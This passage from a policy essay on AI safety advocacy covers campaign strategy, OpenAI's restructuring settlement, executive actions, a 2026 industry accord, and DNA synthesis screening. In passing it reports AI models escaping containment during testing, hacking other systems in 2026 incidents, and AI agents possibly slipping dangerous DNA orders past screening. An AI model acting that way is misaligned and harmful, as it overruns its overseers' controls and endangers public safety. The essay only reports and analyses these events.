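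The canvassing results don't necessarily conflict with ControlAI's campaign, in which 48.5% of legislators signed after a briefing, because the canvassing studies had a comparison group and ControlAI did not. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. Some may also sign because trusted colleagues have, without changing their minds. The signing rate shows that ControlAI is good at getting signatures, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the signatories believe in what they signed.

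Segerie concludes that advocates should return to officials often, and that officials should hear the same message from several independent people. The canvassing research supports this only loosely, because it was about persuading ordinary voters on immigration. Segerie also thinks a policy is fragile if officials adopt it without understanding the reasons for it, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

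Politicians can support some AI safety rules without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The French presidency justified the EU's first obligations on general-purpose AI as a fair division of work between companies, and many supporters of American chip controls care mainly about China. A ban on superintelligence is different because it would require countries to give up something that might be very valuable, and a politician who does not believe in the danger has no reason to support that.

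Believing in the risk is not enough either. In his speech, Burnham publicly accepted that AI might escape human control, but he still put a domestic law second. In Washington, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal could not get a vote on their bill to test AI for loss of control. Advocates therefore need the people who control the legislative timetable to be convinced of the risk, and they need a way to impose consequences for inaction.

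### The dispute over a mass movement

Advocates usually do this through public pressure. Leicht warned in the subtitle of a September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control". The people who start a movement cannot choose who joins it or what those people will demand. Leicht later described one result when criticizing the coalition against preemption, whose members might never accept a compromise that the safety groups wanted.

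One reply from defenders of public campaigning is that advocates cannot keep AI out of partisan politics by staying small, because, as Segerie writes, AI policy is already partisan. This weakens the case for caution but doesn't remove it, since AI policy could become more partisan. In Britain, at least, ControlAI has recruited from all the main parties, and García Martínez found that a legislator's party made little difference to how a meeting went.

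Another reply is that popular anger about AI is useful even when it concerns something else. A reader of Segerie's essay argued that people who oppose data centres already distrust AI companies, and that a capable politician can turn this distrust into support for safety rules. The reader's example was Alex Bores, who ran for Congress campaigning against "tech oligarchs" and lost by about four points when he was expected to lose by ten or more. One race in Manhattan is weak evidence, and Bores already had a record on AI safety. A politician without one might use the same anger to pass a ban on data centres that does not restrict the models.

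Segerie mentions research by the group Seismic which suggests that many people come to worry about AI through concerns about jobs or mental health. If so, a campaign focused only on extinction may reach fewer people than a broader one. But Leicht warns against broader campaigns, because supporters who joined over jobs may be satisfied with a law on jobs.

The British comparison offers some evidence on both sides. The Big Ask and the People's Pledge, the two campaigns it credits with major political change, both had strong public support. Greenpeace's Climate Vote also collected 223,737 pledges from voters but produced only about 10,000 emails to candidates. The Big Ask and the People's Pledge each had one clear demand, a climate law and a referendum respectively, which made it hard for a large coalition to drift from its goal.

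ControlAI also has a single demand, and its local chapters and mailing list of more than 200,000 people could be the start of a movement. But only about a quarter of the people on the list, some 50,000, are British, while 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask.

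## Changing policy without a new law

ControlAI needs a majority in Parliament to get its ban, and most of the other campaigns also needed votes in a legislature. Advocates can sometimes avoid needing those votes by going to people who already have the power to act, such as a state attorney general, a president or the managers of an AI company. These people can decide quickly, but they or their successors may be able to reverse the decision just as quickly.

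### The challenge to OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it started a commercial subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. Investors reportedly disliked this arrangement after the board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

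In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education, and would have no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

No legislature had to approve this plan, but two state attorneys general could challenge it in court. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general is by law the main supervisor of charitable assets in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

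Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the restructuring on October 9, 2024, after news of it came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in an October 2025 statement reposted by TipRanks that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

Campaigners pressed both officials to act. According to The Markup (2025), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen valued the nonprofit's control of OpenAI at $30 billion or more, and wanted California to work out how much a for-profit OpenAI should pay to be free of it. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

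Two weeks later, more than 30 people sent both attorneys general a 25-page letter asking them to block the plan. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) counted nine former OpenAI employees among the signers. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AGI benefits everyone, with building AGI only a means to that end. Giving a for-profit company control of AGI would therefore threaten that purpose, even if it helped OpenAI build AGI faster.

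Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing it for what Semafor described as breach of contract. Twelve former employees filed a brief in the case opposing the loss of nonprofit control.

### Why OpenAI changed its plan

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all. This was 12 days after the open letter, but the letter may not have been the cause. Jennings had been reviewing the plan for almost seven months, and her office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Its announcement doesn't mention the campaigners.

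OpenAI also had its own reason. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit power over the new company's board, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) acknowledges this report. So part of what the campaigners asked for in April was already under discussion in February.

Ten days after changing its plan, OpenAI wrote to Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April 9 petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The letter suggests that OpenAI still thought the attorneys general might listen to its critics. The campaigners wrote to both officials again on May 12, because the new plan removed a cap on investors' profits and left much of the nonprofit's role unclear.

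The campaigners probably helped by supplying legal arguments and making it harder for either official to approve the deal without conditions. But they were pushing two officials who had already opened investigations and could act without anyone else's vote. CAIP had to find support among 535 members of Congress, most of whom had no particular duty to look at its bill.

### What the attorneys general got

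In late October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, in return for 20 commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain compared the result with OpenAI's earlier structure and its first plan:

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
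| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, reportedly | 9–19%, reportedly | 26%, worth about $130 billion |

The most important commitment lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When the new company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

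These promises are legally binding. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed sends disputes to a San Francisco court and can end only if both sides consent in writing. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission, and the state can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

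However, notice does not give an attorney general a veto, so one who objected would probably have to go to court. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may give up under the agreement. The board could therefore end the control that the attorneys general negotiated to protect, although state officials could still argue that doing so breached the nonprofit's duties as a charity.

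The nonprofit's directors also have divided loyalties. When the deal closed, all of them except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on the new company's board. OpenAI had a year to add a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. If most directors put the company first, the nonprofit's power to appoint them gives it little control. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because no one had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Other critics quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw several ways the for-profit company could end up in charge.

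Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, but listed several things it had not won:

- The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI, which OpenAI had once reserved for it.
- The mission does not have to come first in other decisions, such as lobbying.
- OpenAI's charter includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI, and to help it instead. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so it is not legally binding.
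- The full powers of the safety committee are set out in a document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published.

The group also worried about a new financial incentive. The nonprofit is supposed to slow down dangerous releases, but it would gain from rapid growth because it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, because the hack happened during testing. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better containment. The agreement also left Bonta free to use other laws, as he did when he sued OpenAI in November 2026.

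### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, and it gave federal agencies a long list of tasks.

The administration had started with voluntary safety commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023. A White House fact sheet, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, presented these as steps to take while the government worked on regulation. The order followed three months later. No single campaign can take credit for it, since companies, researchers and advocates were all talking to the White House that year.

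The Biden administration then called on Congress to act, as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) recounts. Congress didn't, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A president needs no one's consent to cancel a predecessor's order, and in this case the reporting duty ended with it. (Trump's own December 2025 order against state AI laws is just as easy for a successor to cancel.)

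One result of Biden's order, the AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department announced within days, survived under a new name. An office with staff and working relationships was apparently harder to abolish than a rule, perhaps because the new administration also found it useful.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" on September 14, 2026, but on September 29 he signed a safety accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

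*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. In response to the summer's incidents, the companies also said they would try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

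The accord can't be enforced in court, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. That could work in principle, since a rival may be the first to notice that a company has cut corners. But rivals who all want to move fast also have reason to overlook each other's lapses.

At first the accord had no deadlines. On December 3, officials from the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed on some with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The board committees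 will only "aim" to meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing. The FRONTIER Act would allow roughly twice that long just to write the rules for licensing auditors. The accord is faster partly because it doesn't set out who is qualified to audit an AI company or what an audit must cover.

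Auditors have complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argued that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have an interest in rules on qualifications, which would favour established firms like theirs. But Bullock raised the same problem about Illinois's audit law.

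Advocates can claim credit for only a small part of the accord. It includes outside reviewers, which twenty organisations had asked for in their letter of September 16, but it lets the companies choose the auditor and the standards. Trump had other reasons to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

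The White House was not a neutral supervisor either. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife Anna had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This does not show that the donation bought lenient terms, but it is a reason to doubt the White House would publicly shame a company that broke its word.

### Letting evaluators in

Some companies went further than the accord by letting outside researchers examine their work from inside the company. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, would get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed area of work.

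Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power at Anthropic. Examiners have a legal right to stay at a bank and can order changes. METR has neither power, though it can publish its findings, which bank examiners usually don't do.

Both companies limit that right to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

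These limits had an early effect. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers could check little of METR's reasoning. But METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a criticism that a company-controlled review might have left out.

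These decisions are hard to trace to any campaign because the companies' reasons are not public. Safety groups had long asked for outside evaluation, and repeated the request in the September letter. But Anthropic's announcement came 16 days after it had promised the White House an outside auditor, and both companies were under pressure over their models' escapes. The Delaware and California agreements are easier to explain, because the officials put their demands in writing and OpenAI signed them.

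### Do these measures prepare for a law or replace it?

Supporters of voluntary measures can argue that these measures make a later law easier to write and pass. Auditors learn how to examine an AI company, companies find out what compliance costs, and legislators can copy rules that already work. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Legislation has followed practice before, as with SB 53.

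The accord could also ease Carson's worry that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws before enough auditors were available. If six of the largest AI companies hire auditors this month, some of those auditors will have a year or more of experience by the time a federal law could require audits.

But voluntary measures may remove the reason to pass a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had already ruled out quick legislation, stood with Trump and the executives and called the commitments a statement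 of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The accord was not the reason Congress failed to pass a law that autumn. The Senate talks had already stalled by the day of the signing, when Ted Cruz also blocked the separate bill for an AI Safety Board. At most, the accord gave politicians who opposed a law something to cite.

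The accord doesn't seem to have relieved much pressure since then. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it in the same issue as the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In November Chris Van Hollen promised to seek mandatory evaluations, and Lori Trahan kept revising her bill. The pressure will face a harder test in 2027, when companies can tell the new Congress that they already have auditors and ask why it needs to require them.

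Much may then depend on how good the audits are. If they are thorough and public, legislators can make them compulsory without having to design a new requirement from scratch. But companies may also offer superficial audits as the model for a federal law, much as Governor Hochul used SB 53 as her starting text in New York. Before January 31, advocates who want thorough, public audits to become compulsory can ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor may see and whether it can publish its findings.

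Companies could stop the audits and evaluations much more easily than OpenAI could escape its agreement with California. The table includes SB 53, an ordinary state law, for comparison.

| Route | Speed | Legally binding? | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on OpenAI, 2025 | 12 months from the start of Delaware's review | Yes | OpenAI and the state together; the nonprofit's board can also give up its control |
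| Executive order, 2023 | 11 months after ChatGPT's release | Yes, while in force | Any later president; Trump did so within 15 months |
| White House accord, 2026 | 15 days after Trump's "hoax" remark | No | Any company that signed |
| Evaluators' access, 2026 | 16 days after the accord at Anthropic, about a month later at OpenAI | Only as far as each contract provides | The company, within the terms of its contract |
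| SB 53, 2025 | 8 months from introduction to signature | Yes | California's legislature and governor, or Congress through preemption |

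## Comparing long shots with easy wins

ControlAI is asking for a ban on superintelligence, which no country has yet adopted. Other groups are asking for incident reports or a bigger budget for a testing office. A donor choosing between these campaigns can estimate the expected value of each, meaning its average result if it could be run many times.

### The arithmetic

For a campaign to change policy, the estimate looks like this:

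*Expected value = (rise in the chance of adoption × value if adopted × chance that it takes effect in time) − cost − expected harm from backfire*

The formula uses the rise in the chance of adoption, not the chance itself. A group that raises a law's chance of passing from 60% to 62% has added two percentage points, even if the law passes. The expected harm is the chance that the campaign makes things worse, multiplied by how much worse.

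Suppose two campaigns cost the same and their laws would take effect in time. The easy win adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a modest law worth 1, so the campaign is worth 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. The long shot adds only half a percentage point to the chance of a much stronger law, but that law is worth 50, so the campaign is worth 0.005 × 50 = 0.25.

Now suppose the long shot also has a 1% chance of causing a setback worth 20, perhaps by turning one party against AI rules for years. The expected harm is 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. The long shot is then worth 0.05, half as much as the easy win. Other small changes matter too:

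| Assumption | Easy win | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| No setbacks, both laws in time | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Long shot has a 0.5% chance of the setback | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Long shot has a 1% chance of the setback | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| No setbacks, but the modest law has a 90% chance of being in time and the strong law 40% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Campaign for the modest law lowers the strong law's chance by 0.2 points | 0.00 | 0.25 |
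| Campaign for the modest law raises the strong law's chance by 0.2 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The two campaigns are equally valuable when the chance of a setback is 0.75%. Which one looks better therefore depends on whether the risk is 0.5% or 1%, a difference nobody in politics can detect. The value of the easy win depends just as heavily on its side effects. If campaigning for the modest law makes the strong one 0.2 percentage points less likely, for instance by using up legislators' attention, the campaign achieves nothing overall.

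### Green-Lowe's billion lives

Green-Lowe used similar arithmetic to defend the kind of rules CAIP wanted. He valued a life at $1 million and supposed that regulation had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. That gives an expected benefit of 0.001 × 1 billion × $1 million, or $1 trillion. He estimated that a strict regime would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. Over ten years, that would come to $10.6 billion, about 1% of the expected benefit.

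Most of these numbers could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. A million dollars is a low value for a life, since US agencies commonly use more than ten times that. The costs could be 50 times higher and the rules' benefits would still cover them over a decade.

The result depends on the 0.1% chance and the billion deaths it is multiplied by. Green-Lowe offered the 0.1% as a modest assumption and did not derive it. If the true chance were one in a million, the benefit would be $1 billion, slightly less than one year's costs.

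He also left out the chance that rules backfire. They might push development towards a less careful company, or give people false confidence in a model because it had passed an audit. If the rules had a 0.05% chance of causing the same disaster, half the benefit would disappear, and at 0.1% all of it would. The answer therefore depends on the difference between two small probabilities that nobody can measure. It is reasonable to think that a second opinion prevents more disasters than it causes, but that is a judgement about how audits work, and multiplying by a billion lives doesn't make it more certain.

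Green-Lowe's $1 trillion is also the value of passing a law, whereas a donor pays for a campaign that may fail. At CAIP's budget of about $1.6 million a year, two years of work would cost about $3.2 million. On his figures, this would be worth paying if it raised the law's chance of passing by about one in 300,000. Almost any campaign, even a bad one, could pass that test. The calculation can support the claim that somebody should work on AI regulation, but it cannot help a donor choose between CAIP, a rival group and a different strategy.

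### Guesses that favour optimists

Estimates of a campaign's chance of success usually come from the people running it, who tend to be hopeful. Even honest estimates mislead a donor who picks the highest. If ten groups with equally good plans each guess their chance of success, some will guess too high and others too low, and the donor will fund the group that overestimated the most.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2011 that donors should not take such estimates literally. He argued that they should start from what similar projects usually achieve and move towards a new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies.

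The correction can be strong enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose similar campaigns are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds fall between −1 and 1. If the typical error in a new estimate is *s*, and both the campaigns' values and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected value is the estimate divided by (1 + *s*²). A careful estimate of 1, with a typical error of 0.5, becomes 0.8. A rough estimate of 10, with a typical error of 10, becomes about 0.1, an eighth of the careful estimate's corrected value.

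This correction is too harsh if a few campaigns achieve far more than the rest, because it assumes a bell curve, which makes such successes almost impossible. Karnofsky argued for pursuing them in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". He suspected that a few great successes account for much of the good philanthropy does, just as a few companies earn most of a venture capital fund's profits. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's work on the Green Revolution in farming and Katharine McCormick's funding of research on the contraceptive pill. He was willing to support projects more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value was high enough.

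The examples prove less than they seem to, because people remember the pill and forget the projects that failed. A funder also needs to make enough bets for a success to be likely. In the invented example, the long shot has a 99.5% chance of making no difference to whether the law passes. A funder that backed 100 such campaigns, all independent, would still have a 61% chance that none made a difference. If none did, the funder would have no way to tell bad luck from bad judgement. AI campaigns are also unlikely to be independent, since many need the same few politicians.

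Another reason hits-based giving suits a cheap research project better than a political campaign is that a failed drug trial usually costs only the money spent on it, while a failed campaign may leave behind organised opponents. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to accept a high chance of failure, but it doesn't remove the need to estimate the harm a failed campaign could do.

### How often lobbying changes policy

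The record of ordinary campaigns is a better starting point than an advocate's guess. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues set out to include the dull issues and the failures that journalists and scholars usually miss. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid's payments for social workers in nursing homes.

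The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002. They identified 2,221 advocates and grouped those who wanted the same outcome into 214 sides. They followed each issue for four years. Policy had not changed on almost seven issues in ten after two years, and on six in ten after four.

When policy did change, the change was usually large. By the end of the four years, significant changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one. One modest change was 22 grants of about $150,000 each to help states test babies' hearing. Its supporters had wanted standard health insurance to cover the tests.

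This counts against the idea that asking for less is the normal way to get something, but it does not show that long shots do well. A change counted as significant if it greatly affected the people concerned, as a new drug benefit did for Medicare patients. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be a much larger change. The president also mattered a great deal, since three of the four significant changes on the most prominent issues were major presidential initiatives.

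A writer for the Progressive Policy Institute called changing policy on 40% of issues an "astonishing success rate" for Washington. The rate is high, but it measures how often policy changed, not the chance that a given campaign succeeds. Some of those changes would have happened without the lobbyists who wanted them, and other lobbyists had fought to prevent them. An advocate who used 40% in the formula as the effect of a campaign would overstate that effect, perhaps enormously.

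Baumgartner and colleagues also compared each side's success with its resources, including lobbyists, campaign donations and members. The side with more resources usually had only a slight advantage, too small to be statistically significant. Sides that included organisations from *Fortune*'s list of the 25 most powerful lobbies did no better than others. The main reason is that strong campaigns attract strong opponents. On 17 of the issues, organisations on the list fought each other. Having allies inside government helped a side more than these resources did.

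Green-Lowe argued that if a donor added 30% to a campaign's resources before anyone knew the result, the only reasonable forecast would be that the campaign was more likely to succeed. The lobbying study doesn't refute him, because money could help every campaign even if its effect is hard to detect when both sides have plenty. But the study suggests that an extra dollar helps less than it seems to if the other side responds by spending more.

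Advocates were active for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues in the study. CAIP closed after two years without getting a law passed, but after two years policy had not changed on most of the study's issues either. That outcome is therefore weak evidence about the quality of CAIP's work.

In their 2011 essay *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt advised funders to judge advocates over the long run instead of scoring each campaign, because whether a campaign wins doesn't reliably show how good it was. They suggested looking at how well an organisation reads its opponents, changes tactics and earns the respect of others in its field.

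That advice makes sense for long shots, which almost never produce a result to evaluate. But it also lets funders favour people they already like. Judging CAIP this way would have helped only if its funders had looked closely at its hiring and leadership and explained what they found.

### How long a law lasts

The value of passing a law depends on how many extra years the policy is in force as a result. Analysts of charitable campaigns have often assumed that a successful campaign brings a policy forward by about five years, because it would eventually have passed anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested this assumption using more than 800 U.S. state policies put to close referendums since 1900.

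He compared policies that passed by up to 2.5 percentage points with policies that failed by the same margin. Luck largely decides votes that close, so later differences between the two groups mostly reflect whether the policies passed. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed ones passed within a few years or decades, after which the gap stayed fairly steady. Freitas-Groff concluded that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force, about 20 times the usual assumption. He thought this was mainly because people stop paying attention to an issue once they have voted on it.

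If this holds for AI, any win is more valuable, but winning the wrong policy is also more harmful. A weak law might survive for decades because nobody returns to the subject. Freitas-Groff found smaller effects for policies that affected many people directly or received heavy news coverage, and AI is likely to stay in the news. He also found that when Congress rejects a policy, a weaker version often passes later.

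A law can also remain in force after it has stopped being useful. Freitas-Groff acknowledged that technology might make a policy obsolete, and a computing threshold set in 2024 will not protect anyone in 2124. His findings on policies that narrowly lost may be more useful for AI laws. More than a third of them were eventually in force, so a defeat often delays a policy rather than preventing it.

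*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in local votes on preserving land. For every 100 places where a measure barely failed, voters later faced about 50 more referendums, and approved about 28 more, than in 100 places where one barely passed.

Neither study supports the fear that one defeat ruins an issue's later chances. But both covered measures that almost half of voters supported. A proposal that never gets a sponsor may leave a different impression, and the companies that fight AI bills are better organised than the opponents of a local nature reserve.

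### What an easy win does to the next campaign

Small victories can help a group prepare for a large one. Staff learn how a legislature works, officials learn that the group's facts are reliable, and donors see results from their money. A modest law also creates an office or a routine that legislators can strengthen later.

A forum essay, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, argues that advocacy can backfire when advocates hide their real reason for it. Suppose they fear human extinction but persuade legislators to act on models that help people make biological weapons. Companies then spend heavily on solving that problem, and legislators consider the matter closed. The advocates then have to explain that a different danger worried them all along. Some of their allies will feel misled, and others will have promised voters that they could enjoy AI's benefits once the models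 were safe.

The essay's author has since changed some of these views, and commenters raised good objections. One pointed out that advocates can ask for a modest rule and mention the risk of extinction in the same meeting. Another argued that even a flawed rule gets people used to treating AI as an industry that needs oversight.

The second commenter also compared two strategies with numbers, giving an 80% chance to a world in which AI advances gradually and a 20% chance to one in which it suddenly leaps ahead. Strategy A works half the time if progress is gradual and never if it is sudden. Strategy B works 5% of the time in either world. Overall, strategy A has a 40% chance of success, compared with 5% for strategy B.

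Strategy A is better unless the chance of gradual progress is below 10%, so the forecast could be far off without changing the result. The result is more sensitive to errors about how well the strategies would work. If modest rules have a 5% chance of working in the gradual world instead of 50%, strategy B is better. People who disagree about easy wins often agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether incremental rules would be enough.

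California's SB 53 fits both views. It gave the state a law to build on, but New York's governor also used its text to weaken a stronger bill. An easy win is more likely to help if its text leaves room for a stronger rule, for example by letting an agency raise the standard or letting states go further. Advocates can check for this before they agree to a compromise, which is easier than estimating whether the compromise will change the odds of a future ban by 0.2 points.

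### DNA screening, an easy win that took 20 years

Companies make DNA to order from sequences customers send them. A supplier that checks neither the sequence nor the buyer could unknowingly sell someone part of a dangerous virus. Screening means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and making sure the customer is legitimate. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* calls screening "the canonical example" of how slowly even obvious and cheap measures move.

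The dates below come mainly from *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) and *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks.

| Date | Step in the United States |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | The biologist George Church proposes screening every order |
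| December 2006 | A federal advisory board recommends mandatory standards, and federal funding only for buyers who use compliant suppliers |
| October 2010 | The government issues voluntary guidance |
| April 2024 | The Biden administration makes screening a condition of federal research funding |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement within 90 days |
| November 5, 2026 | The White House publishes the replacement, 15 months late |
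| October 2027 | The new policy takes full effect |

The Biden rules were due to start in April 2025 and become stricter in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Trump's order set them aside, so the government took almost 20 years to return to a condition its own advisers had recommended in 2006.

Epstein and colleagues describe two obstacles that delayed the rules. The advisory board found no scientific consensus on which DNA sequences counted as dangerous. Federal officials then preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it easily and would not need to set up a regulator. Industry opposition does not explain the delay, since seven DNA companies formed a group in 2006 partly to lobby for sensible rules before anything bad happened.

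The guidance shows how an easy win can both help and hinder. The government did not revise it for 13 years, and careful companies had to compete with others that did not pay for checking. But in those years companies also agreed on common methods and built the software needed for a binding rule.

Interest grew quickly after 2022. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) counted 18 federal actions in four years, up from three between 2006 and 2018. They concluded that a policy window had opened. But most of the 18 were reports, letters or bills that Congress did not pass. Even the bill on CAIP's list that would have cost only $5 million made no progress.

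The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise a letter asking Congress to make screening of nucleic acid synthesis mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among those who signed in June, alongside leaders of DNA manufacturers. Few AI policies will ever have broader support, but by mid-November Congress had still not passed a screening law.

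The November policy is stricter than the rules it replaces. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

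Privately funded laboratories can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier, and they carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that a terrorist could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the machines laboratories already own. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

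The delay has also made screening less valuable, which shows that an easy win, like a long shot, can come too late. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that scientists can now assemble genomes from short pieces, so checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. AI agents may also be able to get dangerous orders past many current checks. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening, but they say they might give it a lower priority if technology makes it less effective.

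Segerie chose this case because it was slow, so it can't show how easy wins do on average, but it does limit how easy this one can have been. If screening had a 30% chance of adoption each year, independent of earlier years, the chance of a 20-year wait would have been less than 1 in 1,000. At 10% a year, it would have been about 12%. Advocates who call a measure easy because nobody hates it should probably assume a yearly chance closer to 10%, unless a particular committee chair or official has agreed to push it.

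NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier, and to pass it early in 2027. The White House policy may make that easier, because Congress can copy rules that companies are already preparing to follow. But it may also convince members that the problem is solved. Much of the work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to test the screening systems and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. The policy gives it these duties only "subject to the availability of funding".

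## How groups and funders divide their effort

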